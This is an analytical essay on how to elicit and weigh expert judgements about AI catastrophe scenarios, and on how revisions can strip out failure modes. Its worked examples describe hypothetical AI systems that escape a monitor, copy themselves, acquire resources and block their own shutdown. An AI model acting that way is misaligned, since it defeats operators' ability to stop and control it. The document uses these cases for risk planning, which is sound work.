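In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to human survival for experts and superforecasters. It also surveyed 912 college graduates. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then gave people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are lower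 by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses this result in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the institute later removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number that was left. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. A percentage can also be misleadingly high. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in an interview that she was an optimist about AI causing extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%.

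The follow-up survey changed both the examples and the answer format, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. The effect may well be smaller for them, since many have a figure in mind before they start. But the tournament's background material on AI also showed them seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%. The similarity might be a coincidence, and only a second group that hadn't seen the list could have shown whether it was.

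One result changed little with the format. Respondents judged extinction from any cause 2.5 times as probable as extinction from AI in the first survey, and twice as probable in the second. If the same holds for scenario elements, a panel's view of which element is more doubtful may be much more useful than its percentages. One pair of questions is weak evidence for this, but an organiser can easily check it by giving the panel two versions of the form.

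In a workshop, the anchor may be a famous estimate in the invitation, a sample answer on the form, or the first number that anyone says aloud. Under the IDEA protocol, experts make their first estimates privately, which protects them from their colleagues' numbers but not from those in the briefing. Asking for a number out of 100 helps against misleading detail, but it can distort very small probabilities. Someone who thinks that an element has a probability of 1 in 10,000 has to write either 0 or 1.

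Examples can also help, so removing all of them is not clearly the best solution. During the podcast, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed her answer to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The correct answer was about 1 in 50,000. Karger did not yet know whether such examples improve forecasts on average. Until this is known, it would be sensible to give half the panel examples of mostly rare events and the other half examples of more common ones, and to report both medians.

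### The pull towards caution

Other distortions come from what people expect their colleagues to think of them. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argues that climate scientists have tended to err "on the side of least drama", although critics have often accused them of alarmism. Scientists value restraint, so they may demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. This evidence is about climate science and applies to AI only by analogy.

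Discussions of AI show signs of a similar reluctance. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, present stories in which all or almost all humans die, partly to answer people who ask how this could happen. They write that it can seem "fantastical or aberrant" to be the person who raises such a scenario, even if everyone privately thinks it makes sense. They do not measure this effect, but it can easily arise in a workshop. If ten people each keep quiet because the other nine are quiet, the organiser will record agreement that an element is absurd when nobody thinks so.

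One participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, thought that many others had been influenced by the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10%, which the background material mentioned. In this participant's view, they had taken it as the pessimists' figure and had not wanted to look even crazier by going above it. If so, the number both anchored their estimates and limited what they felt they could respectably say. This is only one person's guess about other people's motives.

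Incentives may add to the reluctance. Karger describes attempts to introduce forecasting systems in American intelligence agencies, where a bad forecast could make an analyst look bad and people might not remember a good one. An expert on an AI panel is in much the same position. Colleagues may tease her for years if she says that an escaped copy could run a hospital's computers and it never happens, but they are unlikely to check whether she stayed silent about it if it does.

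Group members' views do not always converge, however. People in the tournament had four months to share their best arguments and incentives to do so, yet Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views. But the participants met online, and many already held strong opinions. A junior researcher across the table from the head of her laboratory may give way much sooner. Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress on questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Either excessive caution or ignorance of what was coming would produce this error.

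An organiser can recognise these judgements by the kind of objection people make. "This sounds like a film" is about the scenario's tone, while "The backup system would have stopped it" is about the element itself. The AI Impacts rounds of criticism treat the two alike. It helps to ask anyone who objects to the tone which step would fail and why.

A better test is to ask each expert privately for two numbers, her own estimate and her guess at the group's median. The institute's tournament also asked participants to predict other groups' forecasts, but it did so to reward accuracy on questions that nobody can settle before 2100. If most members of a workshop panel privately give an element 20% but expect the group's median to be 5%, the discussion is probably making the element look less credible than the panel thinks it is. The test also works in groups where alarm is the respectable position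 and people with low estimates keep quiet.

### Familiarity with the arguments

An expert may also doubt an element because she has never come across the argument for it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to see how their views of the risk related to their knowledge of ideas from AI safety research. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) One of these ideas was instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

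People who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Familiarity statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. The difference looks larger for scalable oversight, the methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

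Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The correlation fits this explanation, but it could also arise because people who already worry about AI go and read about it. A third factor, such as a person's job, could produce both the familiarity and the worry. AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, made up about 9% of the respondents. They rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57 out of 5 on average, while academics rated it at 3.27. A small group that knows the vocabulary and is very worried could create much of the correlation, so it would be useful to recalculate it without them. About 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

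The survey also included an experiment, which is better suited to questions of cause. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts and compared their views before and after reading. One text was a vivid scenario set in the near future, and another was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or extinction. None had a clear effect, which suggests that a dramatic story does not easily change experts' general views. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters were influenced by a much shorter story, but the two findings are compatible because a person can overrate one event in a story without changing her mind about AI. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, roughly 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. The experiment also tested only a few minutes of reading, which is very different from knowing a field.

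Some readers may hold drama against a text. When asked what was most implausible or problematic about the reading, one participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" and a lack of evidence.

None of this justifies giving less weight to experts who do not know the vocabulary. Field found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with concepts from practical machine learning, so anyone who weighted ratings by familiarity would have to choose which concepts count. It is more useful to ask each expert to note beside every rating whether she already knew the argument for that element. Those who did not can read one page that explains the argument and the best objection to it, then rate the element again. If their ratings barely change, unfamiliarity was probably not the main reason for their doubt.

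### Why one correction is not enough

An organiser who knows only the Polish invasion example might lower every rating of a detailed scenario, and one who knows only the example of the climate scientists might raise every rating of an alarming element. Either adjustment could make the results worse, because a rating alone doesn't show whether it is too high or too low. An expert might give the manager's silence a 10% probability because the product launch raised her estimate from 5%, or because her own manager's presence lowered it from 20%.

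Changing one feature at a time and seeing whether the answer changes is safer. Splitting a panel works for large groups, but with twelve experts each half has only six people, and one unusual opinion can shift the median. In a small panel, the same experts can rate the three or four most important elements twice, for example with and without the launch, or first in the room and then privately the next day. Some will remember their first answer and repeat it, so a changed rating is more informative than an unchanged one, which is only weak evidence that the wording or the audience made no difference. If an expert says 10% in front of her colleagues and 30% in private, the organiser should ask her why and record both numbers with her explanation.

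## Deciding whether to keep, mark, soften or cut an unlikely element

Some elements will still look unlikely after an organiser has checked the ratings. An author can keep such an element, keep it with a label, soften it, replace it with another mechanism that has the same effect, move it to a separate branch, or cut it. The author can't choose from the rating alone, because it doesn't measure what readers would stop thinking about if the element were removed.

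### The data-centre scenario

A scenario from the 2017 workshop in Arizona, published in Arizona State University's booklet *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, shows the differences well because its last step was marked as a stretch but kept. A large technology company wants its data centres to finish tasks faster, so a team installs a system that learns to schedule them. The system receives data on how busy each machine is, which tasks are waiting and how long past tasks took, and it assigns each task to a machine. Its goal is to minimise the time tasks take, giving more weight to important ones.

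The scheduler does well in a test on its own group of machines, and the company puts it to work. A few months later it runs short of memory. An engineer lifts its fixed limit and lets its work go to whichever machines have room, so the scheduler now schedules its own work too. More computing power helps it find better schedules, so it starts more and more copies of itself and gives them very high priority.

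The last step is labelled "Stretch". When the engineers realise what is going on, they launch a task to shut the scheduler down, but the scheduler never assigns that task to a machine. They have to switch off every server by hand to get their computing power back, and some servers are in remote places.

The story illustrates at least seven failure modes:

| Step | Failure mode |
|---|---|
| The team tests the scheduler on separate machines | The test leaves out the conditions that later cause the trouble |
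| An engineer lifts the limit to solve a memory problem | Someone removes a safeguard during routine maintenance |
| The scheduler assigns machines to its own work | A system controls the resources it runs on |
| It starts ever more copies of itself | Pursuit of the goal crowds out the work it was meant to speed up |
| Stretch: the engineers notice once the copies have multiplied | People discover the problem late |
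| Stretch: the shutdown task never runs | The means of stopping a system depends on that system |
| Stretch: someone has to switch off every server by hand | Recovery is slow |

A reader can't tell from the booklet who attached the label or by what standard, because the organisers had pooled several people's contributions, as Krauss explained. "Stretch" could mean that the step is improbable or hard to believe, or that it was an extra challenge for a team that had dealt with the others.

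The step may be unrealistic as written, because engineers can usually log in to a machine and stop a program directly, without going through the scheduler. Staff at a particular company could find out in an afternoon whether they can do this when every machine is overloaded, so this doubtful step leads more directly to a useful check than the others do.

### Keeping the element, with or without a label

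An improbable step can account for most of the expected harm in a scenario. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the steps before the last have a combined probability of 0.2, and that the last step has a probability of 0.1 if they happen. The harm is 1 without the last step and 50 with it. The expected harm is then

- without the last step: 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.18
- with the last step: 0.2 × 0.1 × 50 = 1.00

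The last step happens in only 2% of possible futures, but it accounts for 1.00 of the total expected harm of 1.18, or about 85%. An author who cut it and treated every runaway scheduler as the mild kind would get an expected harm of 0.2, a sixth of the full figure. Even if the panel lowered the probability of the last step, given the earlier steps, from 10% to 2%, it would still account for about half of the expected harm. At 0.1%, it would account for about 5%.

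This argument is easy to abuse, because anyone can make a far-fetched step dominate the total by claiming the harm would be enormous. The estimate of harm therefore needs as much scrutiny as the probability. A ratio of fifty might be reasonable if hospitals and power companies depend on the data centres, but probably not if the company only loses some advertising income.

An element can also be worth keeping when nobody can estimate its probability. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself to rented computers, much as in the 2029 story. Without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would detect it if it happened today, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers that agency would need to have the computers shut down.

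The main risk of keeping the step unchanged is that readers will reject the ordinary steps too. A data-centre engineer who finds the ending absurd could stop reading carefully, even though she has probably seen one of the ordinary steps herself, when a colleague lifted a limit to fix a memory problem. If the author labels the ending as unlikely, the engineer can see that the author knows it is doubtful, and she can discuss the rest of the story without first arguing about the ending.

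"Stretch" is a poor label because it omits the reason for the doubt. A more useful label would be "The median estimate is 10% if the earlier steps happen, with a range of 1% to 40%. The main doubt is that engineers can usually stop a program without using the scheduler." A reader who knows that her company has no other way to stop a program would then see that the doubt does not apply there.

A label should also cover only the doubtful claim. In the booklet, the "Stretch" label covers the whole last step, which includes the late discovery and the remote servers as well as the shutdown task. Few experts would doubt that engineers notice a problem late or that some servers are far away. A planner who skips everything marked "Stretch" would miss these two failure modes because of doubt about the shutdown task.

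### Softening the element

An author could soften the last step by having the shutdown task wait forty minutes behind the scheduler's own copies and then run. This follows naturally from the earlier steps, since the copies have very high priority. A delay is easier to believe than a command that never runs, and readers can still see that the engineers depend on the scheduler itself to stop it. But nobody has to visit the servers any more, so the story no longer illustrates slow recovery.

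Another way is to make the wording vague, for instance by writing that the engineers stop the scheduler "with some difficulty". Few readers would object to this, but they would learn little from it, because they can't design a defence without knowing what the difficulty was.

Softening also changes the estimate of harm, even when it makes a step more probable. Suppose that the forty-minute delay has a probability of 0.3 after the earlier steps and causes a harm of 5. Using the same invented figures for the rest, the expected harm is

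0.2 × 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.44

The panel would be three times as confident in the last step, but the expected harm would fall by almost two-thirds, from 1.18 to 0.44. The actual risk would not have changed, because the author would only have replaced a rare, severe event with a more common, milder one. The author should keep both events if both can happen.

Softening is the right choice when a critic has shown that the strong version couldn't happen but a milder version could. For example, if engineers can always stop the scheduler within an hour, the story should reflect that. Softening is a bad choice when the critic has only said that the strong version is improbable, because the change would then address an objection that nobody made.

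### Replacing the mechanism

The booklet has two versions of how the scheduler gets past its limit. In the sequence of steps, an engineer lifts it. In the introduction to the scenario, engineers set limits that the system could get around by itself, by gaining permissions it should not have, disguising its work as other tasks, manipulating users or taking physical control of machines. An expert who can't believe that a scheduler would manipulate people may still easily believe that an engineer would change a setting.

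The scheduler gets more computing power in both versions, but the failure modes are different. A company could prevent the engineer's mistake by requiring a second person to approve every change to a limit. That rule wouldn't help against a system that disguises its work as somebody else's. An author who replaces one mechanism with the other should note the original as an alternative, or readers will prepare for only the new one.

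A good replacement for the last step might be that the engineers can't sign in because the sign-in service also needs a machine from the scheduler. Their means of stopping the system still depends on the system, and they still have to go to the servers. This also answers the objection that they could log in and stop the program directly. A bad replacement would be an angry employee who deletes the shutdown program. The visible result would be the same, but the story would now be about sabotage, and the natural defence would be to vet employees more carefully.

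Replacing an unlikely mechanism works best when experts doubt the mechanism but accept that the outcome could happen some other way. The author can write down which defence the old and new versions each suggest. If the defences differ, the replacement has changed the failure mode.

### Moving the element to a separate branch

If half the panel considers the last step essential and the other half absurd, the author can write two endings. In the main story, the engineers stop the scheduler after an hour. In a branch from the same moment, the shutdown task never runs. Readers who reject the branch can still use the main story, and the branch can show what several days without computing power would do to the company's customers.

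Nuclear regulators make a similar division. American reactor designers must analyse a set of "design basis events" using cautious assumptions, and the equipment that protects against these events must meet especially strict standards. Studies and operating experience later led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to add requirements for dangerous events outside this set. One was a station blackout, in which a plant loses all alternating current power. Another was a disturbance after which the reactor fails to shut down automatically, which resembles the case of the scheduler that never runs its shutdown task.

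The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule that follows from a presidential order of May 2025, would give such events their own formal category, "beyond design basis events". The NRC first considered putting them in the same category as the others, but decided against it because it had dealt adequately with blackouts and failed shutdowns under less demanding requirements. This supports the idea that an unlikely branch can get less work than the main story and still be useful.

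But the proposal also shows how a separate category can lead to deletion. The requirements for blackouts and failed shutdowns would stay because existing regulations name them, but the NRC acknowledges that the new definition could remove other events from consideration if they turn out to be "non-credible". Similarly, if an author moves an element to a branch, readers may never look at it.

To prevent this, the organiser can name a person to maintain the branch and an observation that would bring it back into the main story. Mengesha and colleagues similarly suggest that officials revisit government plans whenever the conditions they monitor pass agreed signposts. For the data-centre scenario, a signpost might be a large company letting a learning system control the machines it runs on. Waiting for an actual accident, as regulators partly did with reactors, would be a poor policy when the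 accident could be a catastrophe.

### Cutting the element

An author can safely cut a step that contradicts another, repeats a failure mode the story already shows, or adds detail without changing what anyone would do. For example, if the story gave the exact date on which the scheduler runs out of memory, the author could cut it. Shorter scenarios leave more time for discussion, and a panel will probably read the last ten pages of a forty-page scenario badly.

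Without its last step, the data-centre scenario would end with a scheduler that takes more and more machines, and readers would naturally suggest restoring the limit. They would have little reason to ask whether the engineers could stop the scheduler if the limit failed. They also wouldn't learn that the engineers discovered the problem late, because the booklet mentions the engineers' reaction only in the last step.

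All the options leave the first four failure modes in the story. They differ in which of the other three remain:

| What the author does with the last step | Late discovery | Stopping depends on the system | Slow recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it, with or without a label | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Softens it to a forty-minute wait | Yes | Yes, but less clearly | No |
| Softens it to "some difficulty" | Yes | No | No |
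| Has the sign-in service fail instead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has an employee sabotage the shutdown instead | Yes | No | Yes |
| Moves it to a branch | Yes | Only in the branch | Only in the branch |
| Cuts it | No | No | No |

A pilot by Mengesha and colleagues suggests what planners can miss when they cut unlikely scenarios from a set. The researchers listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do in an AI crisis and rated 13 of them against a collection of scenarios. The abilities required only in the worst scenarios, those involving an existential threat, all concerned containment, such as cutting off computing power or isolating an AI model. A planner who had removed those scenarios as too unlikely would have found no reason to prepare for containment. Each ability received at most two ratings, all from the researchers themselves, so they present the result only as an illustration.

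### Screening by probability and consequence

An author who decides on each element separately can easily keep the ideas she likes and cut the ones that embarrass her. Organisations that handle many scenarios use formal rules instead, and these rules differ widely in what they remove.

One of the strictest sets of rules concerns Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. The Department of Energy had to assess how well the site would contain the waste for thousands of years. The assessment considers "features, events and processes", which according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission include rock conditions, the decay of the engineered barriers, and how natural and engineered barriers affect each other.

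The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010) requires the department to leave out anything with less than one chance in 100,000,000 of happening per year. This is about one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years, which is how an earlier version of the standard stated the limit. The department may also leave out more likely things if they would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years. For some assessments, it must use a higher limit of one in 100,000 per year. The site's safety standards were still in force in August 2026, according to the eCFR's *Postclosure Public Health and Environmental Standards*.

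The limit is far below what an AI panel usually means by "unlikely". If the invented figures for the data-centre scenario covered a single year, the whole chain, including the last step, would have a probability of 2%, which is two million times the limit. The last step would also pass the test of consequence, since it raises the expected harm about sixfold, so a panel using this rule could not cut it.

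However, the rule would be difficult to copy for AI scenarios. Geologists can study traces of past eruptions to estimate how often a volcano might erupt, but nobody has a comparable record for schedulers that never run their own shutdown task. An expert who claimed to know that the chance of this was one in 100,000,000 rather than one in 100,000 would be guessing.

The rule also excludes every event below the limit, however harmful it would be. This may be sensible for a waste site, where the possible harm has some physical bounds, but it is much harder to defend when the outcome could be human extinction.

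Analysts could also misuse such a limit by splitting an event into smaller ones. Suppose an event has one chance in 20,000,000 per year, which is above the limit. If they divide it into ten equally likely versions, each has one chance in 200,000,000 and falls below the limit. This can easily happen by accident in a scenario, because every added detail makes a story less probable. Anyone who sets a probability limit should therefore apply it to the failure mode and not to one detailed version of it.

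Despite these problems, two parts of the procedure are worth copying. The test of consequence makes people compare the result with and without an element, which a probability rating never does. And a neighbouring section of the regulations, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the department to give a technical basis for everything it includes or excludes. An AI panel can do this in a sentence per element. The two tests suit an exercise that has to estimate total risk, if somebody can defend the probabilities.

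### The reasonable worst case

The British government uses a looser rule to plan for emergencies. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk once they have excluded "highly unlikely extremes". This is meant to keep planning proportionate. A hospital has to prepare for more than the most likely winter, or a bad one would overwhelm it, but if it prepared for the worst imaginable pandemic it would have no money left for anything else.

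For a pandemic caused by an unknown germ, for instance, officials assume that up to half the population falls ill, and put the likelihood at 5 to 25%. According to the guide, the share who fall ill could be higher or lower. Under the rule, officials discount unlikely versions of a risk, but not necessarily the risk itself. A national power cut stays on the register despite its low likelihood because the consequences would be catastrophic.

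Readers can't tell exactly which versions these assessments exclude. In the 2023 register, the Cabinet Office excluded "highly unlikely variations". The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses a similar method but excludes "extreme or implausible variations". These standards differ because a version can be extremely harmful without being unlikely, and it can seem implausible only because it is unfamiliar.

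What happens to the scheduler's last step could depend on the wording. On the register's scale, a 2% chance within five years falls in the middle band of five, so calling it highly unlikely would be odd. But a panel that had to remove whatever seemed "extreme or implausible" might well cut the step. An internal description of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), requires a "challenging yet plausible" scenario based on appropriate background information. It also lists too little evidence and too specific a description among the problems that can make a risk hard to assess. Evidence about new kinds of AI failure is likely to be scarce, and writers who add detail to make up for this may make the description too specific.

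Mengesha and colleagues criticise the British approach more broadly. Influenza topped the country's register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with COVID-19. This was a serious failure, and it came from using one worst case to represent a whole range of possible diseases. It doesn't show that officials had discounted too many extremes, because even a far worse influenza scenario would still have described influenza.

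They also object that the underlying assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year. The time limit seems the bigger problem for AI, since they note that some forecasts put the probability of severe AI risks well above that threshold. The guide uses a five-year period for accidents and other non-malicious risks, so the two-year limit may matter less for an accident like the scheduler's. It treats AI itself as a "chronic" risk, a long-term pressure that is assessed by a separate method, but officials must also show how AI could cause or worsen sudden emergencies.

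Mengesha and colleagues choose scenarios for variety instead of likelihood. They pick three yes-or-no features in advance, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. If several fit, they take the most severe. This prevents a set from filling up with whatever worries people most at the time. In one American set of 15 national planning scenarios, for example, 12 were about terrorism. The method still depends on which features the planners choose, but others can see and dispute that choice.

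A reasonable worst case suits an organisation that has to decide how many generators or hospital beds to buy. The cause of the emergency may hardly matter to that decision, and the British government prepares for consequences that many risks share. If data centres stop working for a week, their customers need the same backup whether a scheduler, a flood or a cyberattack stopped them. But the company that designs the scheduler has to know the cause, because its engineers need a shutdown command that works without the scheduler.

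### Removing only contradictions

Cross-consistency assessment is the most permissive of the three rules. An analyst compares elements two at a time and removes a combination only if its parts contradict each other. Kilian and colleagues used this method to build scenarios from their 14 dimensions of the future of AI. Ten of the dimensions had three possible conditions and four had four, so the number of complete combinations was

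3¹⁰ × 4⁴ = 15,116,544

Nobody can read that many stories, but each contradiction rules out many of them. If one of the three conditions in one dimension can't occur together with one of the four in another, the analyst can discard one combination in twelve, or about 1.26 million, without needing to know how probable any of them were.

The scheduler's last step would pass this test. It would conflict only with a statement such as "the engineers can always stop the scheduler from a separate control room", and then the author would have to choose between them. That means deciding how the company works, and a reader can check whether the author applied the decision consistently.

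An analyst can still remove too much by treating an unlikely pair of elements as a contradictory one. Suppose most experts on a panel doubt that advanced AI would take more than 40 years to arrive and then become superintelligent very fast. The two are compatible, because AI research could stall for decades and then suddenly succeed. Deleting the pair would remove 1.26 million combinations because of a judgement about probability. Before deleting a pair, the analyst should have to state the contradiction in one sentence, without using words such as "unlikely" or "unrealistic".

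Comparing elements only in pairs can also miss contradictions. Take three statements about an AI agent: it can run only on the company's servers, the company has switched off all its servers, and the agent is still running. Any two can be true together, but not all three, so someone also has to read the finished scenarios.

The greater problem is that the method leaves millions of combinations and gives no help in choosing among them. A story can be consistent and still not be worth considering. The method also can't add a condition that nobody listed. It is nevertheless the best of the three rules for finding failures, because it removes nothing just for being improbable or strange. An organiser who needs a shorter list can then choose a varied set from what remains, as Mengesha and colleagues do.

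One exercise may need all three rules at different stages. A company could remove only contradictions while looking for ways its scheduler might fail, estimate probabilities and consequences for the failures it can measure, and write a reasonable worst case when deciding how much backup to buy. It should choose the limits before anyone rates the elements. Otherwise, a panel that dislikes the last step can see that it was rated at 10% and set the limit at 15% to exclude it.

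## Finding out which failure modes are left after revision

An author can have a good reason for every change to a scenario and still end up with one that no longer warns of anything important. To check for this, the author can list the scenario's failure modes before revising it. People who did not write the scenario then list the failure modes they find in the revised version, and the author compares the two lists and explains every failure mode that has disappeared. Nobody appears to have tested this whole procedure on AI scenarios, but there is evidence about some of the steps. An old experiment about cars that won't start also suggests that, without the original list, experts would be poor at noticing which failure modes are missing.

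### Making the original list

The author should write the original list of failure modes before any expert comments on the scenario, because it is tempting afterward to leave out the ones experts have objected to.

An author who sets out to list "failure modes" may name only the most dramatic event. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate four things that each need their own explanation: the failure that starts the trouble, its spread, the failure of a barrier that should have stopped it, and the loss of any realistic way to recover. Evidence for one of them does not automatically support the others. For the invented 2029 story, the list might look like this:

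| Part | What happens in the story | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating failure | An agent copies its weights to rented servers | An AI system gets out although another AI system is watching it |
| Spread | The copy earns money and rents more servers | An AI system obtains resources of its own |
| Barrier failure | The manager tells no one, four days before a launch | Commercial pressure keeps a warning from people who could act on it |
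| Loss of recovery | No minister will order a shutdown | Officials hear of the system when stopping it has become too costly |

The right-hand column leaves out the launch date and the servers on purpose, since they are elements and not failure modes.

The row for barriers often needs several lines. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss failures of technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance and intervention separately. In the 2029 story, containment fails when the weights get out, but the story doesn't mention any tests the company ran on the agent beforehand. The author should write "none" beside evaluation, so that nobody later thinks the revision removed an evaluation failure.

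The four parts fit accidents better than slow changes. For a permanent loss of human influence, Sienicki and Sienicki describe a different sequence, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems, gradually lose real control over them, and finally lose the means to regain it. This sequence may not start with a single failure, and an author who insists on finding one will either invent it or drop the scenario.

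Engineers use a standard procedure called failure modes and effects analysis, which can score how often a failure occurs and how easily people detect it. Sienicki and Sienicki say they do not follow this procedure or estimate the probability of extinction. A list based on their framework therefore records what a story contains, and the organiser still needs the experts' ratings to know how probable any of it is.

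### Checking who intends the harm

When an exercise has several scenarios, the organiser should also check what the set leaves out. Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy helps because it takes only one or two questions per scenario. The organiser asks whether the deaths were intended and, if so, whether by a state, another institution, an individual or small group, or an AI system. A scenario that fits several of the five categories goes into the earliest one, and "unintentional" comes first.

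Their own stories show how much the answer can change. In the unintentional one, robots come to dominate the economy, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most of the remaining people starve. In the story about states, governments program their drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line, and small violations escalate into a global war. An organiser who had only the 2029 story and the data-centre scenario would have no example of the second kind, since nobody in either wants to kill anyone.

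The five categories cover every event in which all or almost all humans are killed, because "unintentional" includes whatever the other four don't. But a single category can contain hundreds of failure modes, so an organiser who has one scenario in each category has not covered every failure mode.

The taxonomy also covers only killing. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, and their taxonomy has no place for a future in which people survive without any influence. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. If the organiser replaces "intent to kill" with "intent to cause this outcome", combining these outcomes with the five answers about intent gives a grid of 15 cells. An empty cell is a reason to ask whether anyone can think of a scenario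 for it, but it doesn't prove there is a gap, because some combinations may make little sense.

### Having other people list what is left

Authors are poor judges of their own revised scenarios because they know what each passage is meant to illustrate. They may still see a failure mode in a sentence that no longer conveys it to new readers, who have only the text.

One study gives some evidence of how well authors and readers agree on which failure mode a scenario shows, though its scenarios describe everyday uses of chatbots and not catastrophes. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, wrote 24 short scenarios to illustrate 12 failure modes. In one, a user wants a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and the chatbot suggests one with a cereal that contains nuts. Eight experts in responsible AI then checked which failure modes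 the scenarios represented. As a result, the researchers moved two scenarios to a different failure mode and noted other plausible failure modes for four more. The other 18 needed neither change.

Even though the texts were only a few sentences long and every failure mode had a written definition, a quarter of the scenarios were misclassified or ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a legal chatbot drafts a letter to contest a parking ticket and cites precedents that do not exist. The researchers classified this as a lack of openness about what the tool can do, but it is also an example of a model making things up. A company would address the first problem by warning users more clearly and the second by improving the model.

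Agreement will probably be worse for a long catastrophe scenario. In a review for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked at published scenarios about losing control of AI. They grouped the scenarios by outcome because most had several mechanisms, often cascading, which were "largely impossible" to separate and categorise consistently. This is a serious objection to listing failure modes at all, but a before-and-after comparison is easier. They wanted one category for each scenario, across texts by many authors. In a before-and-after comparison, a scenario can have as many entries as it needs, and both versions tell largely the same story. Readers will probably still disagree about where one failure mode ends and the next begins.

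Readers may also overlook certain kinds of failure. Li and colleagues gave their scenarios to 960 members of the public in the United States. These readers were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that come from earlier choices, such as how developers collect and use data. Experts should do better, but a catastrophe scenario also puts the most visible events in the foreground. It is therefore worth asking readers specifically about each of the four stages in Li and colleagues' taxonomy: design, development and testing, release, and use.

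Readers should first write down whatever they notice, without seeing the original list or the reviewers' objections. The organiser should ask about the four stages only after that. Finally, readers can go through the original list and, for each failure mode, copy out the sentence from the story that illustrates it. If nobody can find such a sentence, the failure mode is gone, even if the author feels the story implies it.

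Some failures may be missing from both lists. Li and colleagues left out one known failure mode, AI systems' consumption of resources, because it rarely shows up in a single incident. A failure that builds up over thousands of harmless events is hard to turn into a story, and comparing two versions of a story won't reveal it.

### How many readers are enough

A reader can miss a failure mode that is still in the text. Suppose each reader has a 50% chance of noticing it, and that they read independently. The probability that all of them miss it is

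- with one reader: 50%
- with two readers: 0.5² = 25%
- with four readers: 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

Four readers therefore seem a sensible minimum for an important scenario, but the real minimum is higher because people with the same training tend to miss the same things.

It is even better to have another four new readers list the failure modes in the original version. If three of them mention that officials hear of the system too late, and no reader of the revised version does, the revision has probably removed this failure mode. If only one of the four mentions it, it was hard to see from the start, and the author can't conclude that the revision removed it.

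The organiser should compare the entries, not just count them. An author could split "a warning does not get through" into three entries, one each for the engineer, the manager and the company's board, and then have more failure modes after the revision than before.

### Explaining every loss

Suppose that reviewers doubted three elements of the 2029 story, and the author revised each of them. The weights now leak out over several weeks. The copy no longer earns money but stays on the servers it first rented. At the end, a minister orders a shutdown, and the hospitals switch to another service within a day. Four new readers then read the revised story, with this result:

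| Failure mode on the original list | Readers who find it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system gets out although another AI system is watching it | 4 of 4 | Still there |
| An AI system obtains resources of its own | 0 of 4 | The author deleted the freelance work for lack of evidence |
| Commercial pressure keeps a warning from people who could act on it | 3 of 4 | Still there |
| Officials hear of the system when stopping it has become too costly | 0 of 4 | A reviewer thought ministers would order a shutdown, so the author changed the ending |

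None of these changes is absurd, but the story has lost the failure mode that was its main point. The reviewer said only that ministers would probably act, so the author could have kept the ending and labelled it with the reviewer's estimate.

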